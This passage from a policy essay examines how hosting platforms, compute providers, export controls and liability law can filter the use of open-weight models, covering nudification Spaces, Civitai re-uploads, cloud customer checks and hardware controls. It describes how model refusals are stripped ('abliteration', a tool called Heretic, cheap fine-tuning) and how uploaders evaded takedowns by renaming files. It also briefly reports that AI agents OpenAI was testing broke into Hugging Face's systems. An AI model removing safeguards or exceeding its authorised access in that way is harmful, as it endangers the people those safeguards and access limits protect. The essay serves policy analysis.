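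A platform could also hide a model in its rankings without deleting it. Researchers who have the address could still study the model, while someone searching for a tool to make nude images of a classmate wouldn't see it. General search engines would have to cooperate, because people could also find the model through them. When the European Union's ban on AI systems for making non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, the European Commission asked Google Search, two app stores and Meta how they prevent such apps from spreading, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian news report.

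### Models that run on the platform

Hugging Face also runs models. Its 1.5 million Spaces are demonstrations that people can use in a browser. For *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and used a language model to check the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed evidence of checking the output for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or the uploaded picture. Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested nine models that power leading image-editing Spaces, and seven undressed a person in an AI-generated picture when asked to in one plain sentence.

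The researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask for. These Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. The researchers classified 73% as sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor.

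Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use, but it could also be an overestimate. A user who got the error message and reworded the request several times would count several times, and people who want sexual images may be more persistent than people who want to remove a background. Even if the true share were half as large, though, such abuse would not be rare.

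In a letter of 30 July 2026, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan cited the audit and pressed Hugging Face about enforcement. On 5 August the researchers updated the web page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) to report that they had built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. Hugging Face could presumably run a similar test across the site.

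Hugging Face has the most control over Spaces, its hosted one-click demonstrations. It can switch one off for everyone, much as OpenAI could with GPT-4o, and the people who depend on a Space are the least able to run the model themselves. Removing a Space should therefore stop more misuse per affected user than removing a file that experienced hobbyists have already saved.

### Civitai bans models of real people

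Many of the files on Civitai, the image-model site, are adapters that make a larger model draw in a certain style or depict a certain person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 adapted models on Civitai and Hugging Face that were intended to produce images of identifiable people. The overwhelming majority were on Civitai.

In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site blamed pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Payment firms could exert this pressure without examining any models, because a site that can't take card payments may have to close.

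Civitai promised uploaders a short grace period before it removed their models. Users had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier that month, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change, and the announcement sped up their work. Someone wrote a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media could identify over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

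Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, so roughly a tenth had resurfaced on one other site within about two months. That tenth may have accounted for a larger share of the deleted models' use, because archivists probably saved the most popular models early. Copies on private disks or other sites would increase the share that survived.

The archivists disguised their uploads to Hugging Face with names such as "Test model", and searching for a celebrity's name didn't find them. To help people find the models, the archivists built a separate website where users could look up a deleted model and get a link to its new location. Removal makes a model harder to find only until somebody builds an index like this one. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that finding the material was not difficult.

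Hugging Face could also have used the index to find the copies. Civitai identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so identical files have the same hash whatever their names. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich, had a list of the deleted models with their hashes, and a reporter used their data and the archivists' site to locate the re-uploads. Hugging Face could have compared such a list with its own files and blocked matches at upload. An uploader can defeat this check by changing a single byte, which changes the hash, but the archivists would then have had to alter thousands of files and update their index.

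Instead, Hugging Face waited for complaints. It didn't answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still online more than a week after 404 Media published its report. When Transformer sent the company a list of addresses in late July, it removed some of the models but left others, including a video model that referred to an actress's appearance in a film released when she was 15. One model of the same actress had been available for almost five months, so it must have reached Hugging Face before Civitai announced its ban. Under Hugging Face's policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, clear violations are "subject to immediate action".

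Such delays matter because takedowns contain a model only if the platform removes copies faster than users re-upload them. Closing accounts would have been faster than removing files one at a time, since a handful of users had uploaded much of the archive. Hugging Face hadn't banned any of the prolific uploaders that Transformer checked, and their accounts still offered many similar models.

The ban did remove these models from their main public site, where anyone could browse them by name. But neither news report gives download counts for the re-uploads, so it is unclear how much their use fell. It is also unclear why the pressure on Civitai didn't extend to Hugging Face. One likely reason is that Hugging Face, then valued at over $4.5 billion and backed by Google, Amazon and Nvidia, depended less on card payments from hobbyists.

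### One model removed, thousands still available

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber" use. The maker of this version had "abliterated" the model, which means they had found and disabled the small part of its internal workings that controls refusals. Stokel-Walker reported in November that the account that had posted it still offered several other models with their safeguards removed, including another version of GLM-5.3. Other accounts advertised models for attacking computer systems, and the makers of one said they had tested it by having it write ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

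This may be because someone complained about that model. Its name also made it easy to argue that it was "designed" for unauthorised access. If the name was the deciding factor, the uploader could have kept the same weights online by renaming them. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* sets out a broader test for sexual and extremist material. GitHub forbids projects that encourage or even suggest the prohibited uses, and considers how a project is configured and how its maker markets it. A similar test for hacking would catch more of the models Stokel-Walker found, but it would still miss a plain one with no description.

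More than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The security company ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads of such models in a 30-day period and found that the number of new ones published per month rose from 75 in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026. Any removals by Hugging Face during this period did not stop the growth.

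These counts depend on uploaders labelling their own models, and those labels would be a poor basis for enforcement. If Hugging Face deleted every model tagged "uncensored", uploaders would stop using the tag. It would help to infer missing safeguards from a model's parent and training data, as Lin and colleagues did, but uploaders can leave out those details too. A more reliable check would be to send each model a set of harmful requests and count how many it answers. Testing millions of models this way is expensive, but Hugging Face could begin with the most downloaded.

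It is also unclear how much removing these models would reduce the danger. Stokel-Walker cites a September test in which Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 exploited known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. Anyone can download the original and disable its refusals with a free tool called Heretic, so a skilled attacker would lose little if the ready-made versions disappeared. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could do this themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering the result to everyone. The ready-made versions matter more to people who can't use such a tool or don't know that it exists.

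### Mirrors and other sites

Hugging Face has leverage because it is the first place so many people and programs go for models. When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the site, for example, links to the model broke. A model available only from a private server or over BitTorrent is much less convenient to find, check and update.

But removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove it from other services. Faisal reports that after Hugging Face disabled the five models containing a trojan, a copy of one was still available on Ollama, a service that distributes models for home computers. Nobody had a good reason to preserve that file, whereas safety-stripped models have committed users, and some companies sell access to them. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes one such company, which hadn't yet introduced robust identity checks.

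Removing models often could also weaken hosting platforms' ability to filter them. AI-Radar's *Noema Atlas* describes a network that passes model weights directly between users' machines, so that they needn't rely on Hugging Face alone. Its developers were responding to fears that a government might restrict access to Chinese models, and AI-Radar mentions the suspension of Fable 5 among the events that had alarmed users. Few people will bother with such a network if hosts remove only models that most users are glad to see gone. If hosts removed popular models for political reasons, more people would join the network, which could then be used to share harmful models too.

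### Security research and other lawful uses

People also have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine", which needn't have a criminal purpose. SC Media notes that some security firms use uncensored models for red-teaming, attacking a client's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Other firms prefer to fine-tune ordinary models.

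In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions. When the security team tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, the model's safeguards blocked the work. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report on a talk by co-founder Thomas Wolf, says that the team tried several models before turning to an open one, which it could adapt and run on its own machines.

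This is good evidence that defenders need open models, but it doesn't show that they need anonymous access to models with their safeguards removed. Hugging Face's engineers could adapt a model themselves, as could many professional security teams. Checking users' identity and employer before granting access would inconvenience these teams less than deleting the models would, but it would exclude hobbyists and independent researchers, who find many vulnerabilities. The objection to removal is fairly strong for general-purpose models with their refusals disabled, because attackers and defenders can use the same file.

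It is much weaker for an adapter whose only function is to put a particular woman into pornography. But a broad rule against such adapters can also block lawful work. Civitai's ban covered every real person, and the models it removed included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire. Hugging Face's rule about consent to sexual content is narrower and would still allow models like the Putin ones if the company enforced it.

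### Nvidia's planned purchase

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would change who makes these decisions. The sale had not closed in autumn 2026, so Hugging Face's present management was responsible for the removals and omissions in those months. After the sale, Nvidia could rewrite the content policy, change the search ranking or start testing Spaces automatically.

Nvidia profits when people run more open models, and strict moderation would do little for its sales. Jensen Huang's promise of openness also makes it awkward for Nvidia to exclude a developer, although the promise doesn't prevent the company from removing individual models.

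Nvidia has more to lose from a scandal than Hugging Face did, and governments have more ways to put pressure on it. The US government already restricts its chip sales to China. An administration that wanted Chinese models off the site could offer to relax those restrictions or threaten to tighten them, without a law about model hosting. This pressure could get a dangerous model removed quickly, but also a harmless one because of where its developer is based.

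## Compute providers as a filter

A model has to be loaded onto processors before anyone can use it. Hosting platforms influence where people get the model file, but compute providers, the firms that rent out processors or run models for customers, own much of the hardware that can run it. Publishing a model's weights reduces any one firm's power to block its use. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot could have switched K3 off for everyone before the weights were published, but afterwards each firm running a copy could switch it off only for its own customers.

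### Three places to run a public model

| Where the model runs | What the provider can see | What the provider can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that serves the model to customers | The account, the model, the requests and the answers | A request, a customer or the model itself |
| Rented processors | The account, the bill, and how hard the hardware works | A customer or a type of work |
| The user's own machine | Nothing, because there is no provider | Nothing |

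*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what developers can do with a model they run on their own machines: monitor its use, limit the number of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A firm that serves someone else's open model can do the same for its own customers. It could, for instance, put a classifier like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 in front of K3. But if one firm turns a customer away, the customer can send the same request to a competitor.

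People who rent processors install the model themselves, so the provider can see that a machine is in use but not the conversations on it. Installing a model takes less skill than it used to. Vast.ai, which rents out processors, advertises ready-to-run templates in *Kimi K3*. The provider can tell which model a customer is running if they pick the template, but not if they upload a copy under another name.

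On a private machine, the only safeguards are the ones the user leaves in place. Developers can publish protective tools with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that users can trivially disable them.

### How much memory a model needs

Memory mostly determines which of these places a user can choose, because a model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the processors' memory. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

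Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Moonshot published them in a 4-bit format. At half a byte each, the weights need about 1.4 terabytes of memory. A common data-centre processor has 80 gigabytes, so K3 needs at least 18 of them (1,400 / 80 = 17.5). The true number is a little higher, because the published files contain some weights at higher precision and a running model also needs working memory. According to Vast.ai's page, eight of Nvidia's newer B300 processors are enough, but owning such equipment is too expensive for many teams.

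A model with 27 billion parameters needs only about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a gaming card with 24. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, makes the estimate more realistic by adding two items:

memory = weights + cache + overhead

The cache holds the model's intermediate results for the text so far. Epoch allows 0.54 bytes per parameter, 6.6 gibibytes of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens, and 2 gibibytes of overhead (a gibibyte is about 1.07 gigabytes). The largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters on Nvidia's RTX 4090 card and about 40 billion on the RTX 5090, which each cost under $2,500. Models that reason at length need more cache, which Epoch puts at 15 gibibytes for 20,000 tokens. By the same formula, the limits then fall to about 11 billion and 25 billion parameters.

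A computer with too little memory to hold a model may still be able to run it slowly. K3 has 896 "experts" but uses only 16 for each token, so a token requires roughly 25 gigabytes of expert weights. A home computer could read those from its disk as needed. At 7 gigabytes per second, each token would take about three and a half seconds, and a 500-token answer about half an hour. That is too slow for ordinary chat, but someone who needed a single dangerous answer might wait.

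A filter at compute providers could therefore reach most use of K3 but very little use of a 27-billion-parameter model. It would also miss many of the image models that people use to make sexual images of others, because those models are small enough to run on a laptop.

### How soon frontier performance reaches home computers

Using data up to August 2025, Epoch estimated that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the best performance of any model from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was about 7 months on two sets of exam-style questions, 6 months on a combined index, and 12 months on LM Arena, where people compare models' answers. Epoch warns that developers may tune small models for particular benchmarks, which would make the practical lag longer than the measured one. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this.

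More recent estimates measure slightly different things. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, but that average includes models like K3 that need a data centre to run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap in cyberattack skills at six to seven months.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best open model that could run on a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's memory had not grown. The later score is for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which fits only when many of its weights are compressed to about two bits each. Compression this heavy usually lowers quality, so the laptop version may score below 47. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as good as the Chinese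 GLM-5.2 within about 18 months. He has a local AI company, so he would benefit if the forecast proved right.

A filter can thus block access to a model while people get similar abilities from another one. K3 won't fit on a gaming card, but a smaller model with similar abilities might within a year or two. Distillation can make the wait much shorter. DeepSeek published a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers in the same month as R1 itself, and by Epoch's formula it fits on an RTX 5090. The main benefit compute providers can offer a regulator is time to prepare defences before a dangerous ability reaches home computers.

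### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and airlines refuse to board certain passengers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that compute providers do something similar for AI. They describe four roles:

- Security means protecting customers' models from theft.
- Record keeping means storing information about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
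- Verification means checking who customers are and whether their work matches what they reported, for example whether a model they deploy has a required licence.
- Enforcement means limiting or cutting off customers who break the rules, refusing to deploy a model that doesn't comply, or disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

Providers already have much of the necessary information. Heim and his co-authors argue that billing records and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to show whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the work used. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers can't tell which data went into training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

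However, the proposal is aimed at developers of the most advanced models, so its thresholds target customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Running an open model costs far less. At an assumed $5 per processor per hour, eight B300s cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 for a year of continuous use. A criminal group could run K3 all year for less than a twentieth of the lowest spending the proposal targets, and most groups would need it for only a few hours.

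Heim and colleagues also leave out services that offer ready-made models, although they say the same roles could help governments that wanted to regulate those services. This omission matters for open models because a firm that serves a model can see far more than one that rents out machines.

Regulators could lower the threshold to cover anyone renting enough memory for K3. That would mean checking universities, start-ups and film studios, almost all of them doing something harmless. Identity checks might still be worthwhile because they deter people who fear being traced, but providers couldn't closely examine every such customer's work.

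### The American rule that never took effect

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed customer checks for cloud companies. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the proposal would require American providers and their foreign resellers to run a customer identification programme. It would also let the department restrict or prohibit access by certain foreign persons or from certain countries. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

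The proposal would have done little about the use of open models even if it had become law. It required reports on training, so a foreign customer who rented eight processors to run K3 would have had to prove their identity, but the rental would not have triggered a report. According to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), the proposal covered services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". A company that only uses K3 to answer customers' prompts would seem to fall outside that definition.

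The department never finished the rule. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces it to two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The Trump administration revoked the AI order, which was the basis for the reports on training. The customer checks were also based on the 2021 order, so the department could still adopt them. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* assumes that a final rule is still coming and that companies will have a year to comply, but VOVE ID sells identity checks and would benefit from such a rule.

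### Privacy and disguised models

Many companies choose open models so that nobody else sees their data. A hospital may run a model on rented processors because it can't send patient records to OpenAI. If the provider had to inspect what ran on its machines, the hospital would lose much of that privacy. Heim and colleagues play down the loss of privacy, arguing that their scheme concerns a few large companies and that data protection law mostly protects individuals. Their argument gets weaker as the threshold comes down and the scheme covers more customers.

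Inspection might not identify the model anyway. Exact file matching is as easy to defeat here as on a hosting platform. Comparing the weights, as Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen did, would work better. A firm that serves a model has the weights and can compare them at any time. A firm that rents out processors would have to search its customers' machines, and a customer can keep the files encrypted until they are in use. Hardware data alone can't distinguish a safety-stripped K3 from the original.

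Heim and colleagues hope that providers will eventually offer "confidential computing", which would let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest. A customer might prove, for example, that the model on a machine exactly matches one that a regulator has approved. This works for a list of permitted models, but for a list of forbidden ones it has the same weakness as file matching. A list of permitted models would also exclude all private fine-tuned versions until someone had tested them, which would remove one of the main reasons to use open models.

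### Foreign providers and displaced users

An American rule would cover a large share of the world's AI hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. But running a model takes so little computing power that even a small share beyond the rule's reach could serve everyone American providers refused. Chinese firms also have a commercial reason to take those customers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes their strategy as giving away the weights and selling the services around them. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on other countries joining, because otherwise AI work will move to places with less oversight.

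Gomes makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and their own machines, where nobody can audit what they do. A regulator could then know less than before while the risk stayed about the same.

His evidence shows that some people evade restrictions, but not that most do. In one survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. A company counts towards that figure whether one employee broke the ban or all of them did. He also mentions a smuggling network that shipped at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025, despite American export controls. People who go to such lengths are probably the most determined users, and a regulator may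 worry about them most, but casual users often give up when something becomes inconvenient.

The objection is strongest when users can easily leave a provider that supervised them well. Users of a 27-billion-parameter model can move to their own computers in an afternoon, and a crackdown on the firms serving it would mainly destroy records that investigators might need. Users of K3 have to find another provider, which is harder, and driving them away loses very little oversight if their old provider never looked at their requests. Gomes thinks supervised clouds with subsidised access would keep more people under oversight, although not those deliberately avoiding it.

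### Controls built into the processors

Gomes prefers to put the checks into the hardware, so that they apply wherever somebody runs a model. The best-known proposal, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), would add a second processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This guarantee processor could confirm, for example, that a training run used less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing anything else. The chip's owner or a group of governments could set and update the rules.

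Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only on approved installations, which prevents unauthorised copying.
3. Chips regularly report that they comply, and lose some of their abilities if they miss a deadline.

These rules fit open models badly. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20, and he criticises European regulation for missing such small changes. A record of large training runs would miss them too. The rule about approved installations conflicts with publishing the weights, because a file that anyone can download will run on any chip that doesn't check for approval. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could read them, but the model would then no longer be open in the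 usual sense. The regular reports would help investigators by showing who has the chips, but they wouldn't show which models the chips run.

Older chips without the controls are another gap. Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, where governments restricted new production and waited for old equipment to wear out. The older chips' share of computing power could fall quickly. According to Epoch's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate and every new chip had the controls, chips without them would make up 40% of the total after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But the old chips would still exist, and K3 needs only 18 of them. The falling share matters more for training the next large model, which takes many thousands of chips, than for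 running one that is already public.

Building the controls into chips requires the cooperation of a few companies, chiefly Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Gomes considers getting that cooperation a bigger obstacle than the engineering. He hopes manufacturers will accept the controls in return for permission to sell to more countries. Most of his proposals concern data-centre chips, so gaming cards and laptops would remain outside the filter.

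### Where export controls can still act

According to National Law Review, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 in an unpublished letter. The suspension worked because Anthropic ran the model and could comply. A similar letter to Moonshot about K3 would achieve nothing now that the model's weights are public, even if Moonshot wanted to comply. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work after a model is published, but "only at the right chokepoints".

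Once a model is public, the obvious places to filter its use are the sale of processors and access to rented ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. VOVE ID says that some export licences for advanced chips have required customer checks since January 2026, which would give Washington some influence over foreign providers that buy from Nvidia. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* says the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export controls to cloud AI services. The article argues that broad restrictions would send foreign customers to America's competitors.

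Some chips also get past export controls. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. At an assumed $40,000 per processor, including its share of the server, $3 billion would buy 75,000 processors, enough to run about 4,000 copies of K3. China also makes its own chips. Export controls can make large-scale use more expensive and slow the training of new models, but they can't keep a country from running a model it already has.

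Washington has more influence over American clouds. It could order Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop serving K3 or renting processors to people who run it, and most of their customers would probably switch to another model rather than move their business abroad. That would considerably reduce K3's use, but mostly among legitimate businesses, which Dario Amodei thought least likely to misuse a Chinese model.

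## Liability and criminal law as a filter

A court cannot delete every copy of a published model, but it can order the developer to pay for harm, fine a company that hosts the model, or imprison someone who commits a crime with it. Liability and punishment keep a model out of use only if people fear them enough not to publish, host, modify, run or keep it. The decision to publish matters most for selection, because it is the last one that a single actor makes for everyone.

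### What a developer expects to pay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm expects to earn $30 million by publishing a model, and that there is a 1% chance someone will use it to cause $5 billion in harm. The expected harm is $50 million. If the firm had to pay for all of it, publishing would lose $20 million on average, so the firm would keep the weights private. If courts held the firm liable for only 40% of the harm, it would expect to pay $20 million and gain $10 million on average, so it would publish.

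In general, a firm that cares only about money publishes when

B > s × p × H

Here B is what the firm earns by publishing, p is the probability of the harm, H is the size of the harm, and s is the share of H that the firm ends up paying. In the example, liability deters the firm only if s is above 60%.

The share of harm a developer pays for, s, can be low even if every victim who wins in court is fully compensated. If victims could prove which model caused the harm in 80% of cases, and courts held the developer responsible in half of those, s would be 40%. A firm also can't pay more than it owns. With $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance of having to pay damages, it would expect to lose at most $10 million, so it would publish the model even under full liability.

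Liability can also change what a firm publishes. Suppose the firm could spend $18 million on removing dangerous material from the training data, which would cut the chance of harm to 0.2%. Under full liability, it would expect to pay $10 million in damages and would earn $2 million by publishing the safer model. If it were liable for only 40% of the damages, it would earn $8 million from the safer model and $10 million from the original, so it would publish the original.

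This assumes that the firm knows p, but nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster well. A firm that wrongly believed the chance was 0.1% would expect to pay only $5 million under full liability and would publish the original model.

### The possible defendants

| Defendant | What the law could deter | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Publishing the weights | Tracing the harm to the model, and the criminal in between |
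| Modifier | Removing safeguards, or training the model for a harmful purpose | Many are anonymous or abroad |
| Hosting platform | Keeping the file online | Often exempt until it knows about the file |
| Deployer, a firm that builds the model into a product | Offering an unsafe product | May operate from another country |
| User | Committing the harm | Finding the person |

A victim who sues a developer has to show which model the attacker used. Malicious code isn't labelled with the model that generated it, and when a model runs on a private machine, no company has a record of the conversation. Even investigators who seize the machine may find an unlabelled derivative, perhaps a merger of several developers' models.

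Courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement to prove whose product caused the harm. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let women harmed by the drug DES sue several manufacturers without proving whose pills their mothers had taken, and divided liability by market share. But the pills were essentially identical, while models differ greatly in what they will help with. Dividing liability by downloads would make a cautious developer pay for harm done with a reckless developer's model, and downloads are a poor measure of use.

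The developer can also use marginal risk as a legal defence, by arguing that the attacker would have managed without its model.

Foreseeability is probably less of an obstacle to liability than it used to be. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that even the ordinary use of AI models, open or closed, poses foreseeable risks. He describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The instructions may not have worked, but a developer could hardly claim afterwards that nobody had thought of the danger.

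A developer that tests its model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, produces a record of what it foresaw, which victims can use against it, while a developer that doesn't test can plead ignorance. Liability therefore discourages testing unless courts treat the failure to test as negligent in itself.

A bigger obstacle for victims is that courts are often reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for a customer's deliberate crime. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided illegal sales to cartels. But a federal statute shields gunmakers from most such lawsuits. AI developers have no equivalent protection, so a negligence claim against a developer might get further.

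The ease of removing safeguards could help either the developer or the victim in a lawsuit. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) puts the cost for a dedicated bad actor at under $200. The developer would argue that it published a safe model and someone else made a dangerous one. The victim would reply that everyone in the industry knew how cheaply the safeguards could be removed.

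The case for holding the original developer liable is stronger when the harm is accidental. Nobel and colleagues mention that Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash have used Meta's Llama for work such as customer service and document review. A deployer that finds a flaw in the model can add its own checks, but without the training data it may be unable to correct the cause and may have to ask the developer for a new version. If only deployers were liable, the developer would have little reason to fix the flaw, even though it is best able to do so.

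Laws that target users avoid most of these difficulties. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force, on 6 February 2026, a British offence of creating fake intimate images of an adult or asking someone else to create them. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove which model made the image or what its developer foresaw. But police have to find the offender first, and by then the victim has already been harmed.

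### European law and its exemptions

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. Courts can presume either the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that someone else's act contributed to the damage.

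These rules would make it much easier to sue over a published model, except that the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts will have to decide how this exclusion applies to companies that give away the weights and sell services around them, which looks like a commercial activity. Some developers' models may also not count as open source. Nobel and colleagues point out that the Llama 3.2 licence forbids certain uses and requires very large companies to get Meta's permission, and that both terms conflict with the usual definition of open source.

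The exclusion is more useful to people who strip safeguards from models. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, which would cover a company selling an uncensored model. But a hobbyist who releases the same model for free under an open-source licence is outside the directive. Many of the safety-stripped variants on Hugging Face probably come from such hobbyists.

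Other limits apply even to commercial developers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data, so a company that suffers a cyberattack cannot claim. A model that writes malware on request may not count as defective, since it did what the user asked. Claims also normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, but a copy of the weights can last longer.

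The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers instead of compensating victims. It exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, but the exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask the developer to withdraw or recall the model, but for an open model the developer could only delete the download page, as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2, and could not remove copies already downloaded.

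The Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices, which since 2 December 2026 have included AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. But the prohibitions concern supplying and using AI systems, not storing them, and the Act generally doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. So national criminal law has to deal with someone who runs such a system at home.

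### The American gap

The United States has no federal statute that specifically assigns responsibility for harm done with published weights. The government relied on export controls even for Fable 5, a closed model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that those laws were not meant for this purpose and that the government should have created a new legal authority.

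In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, the one federal rule that dealt directly with weights. According to Gomes, it exempted open models because the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" allowed for a later change in policy, but the Trump administration began withdrawing the whole rule that May.

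Ordinary negligence and product liability law still applies, though victims have had more success getting claims heard against companies that run their own chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed. The company ran the service and held records of the conversations, so nobody needed to work out which model was involved. There is no leading American case against a developer over what a stranger did with downloaded weights. Platforms that host the files may also have a defence under Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from many claims over material their users post.

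New federal liability seems unlikely for now. In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" in its child-safety rules (quoted in Tree of Woe, 2026, *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II*). The recommendations would still let states enforce general laws against child abuse material, including material made with AI.

### A ban on possession

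None of these rules requires someone who already has a model to delete it, but a British law does for one narrow category. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover a file of weights or an adapter. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

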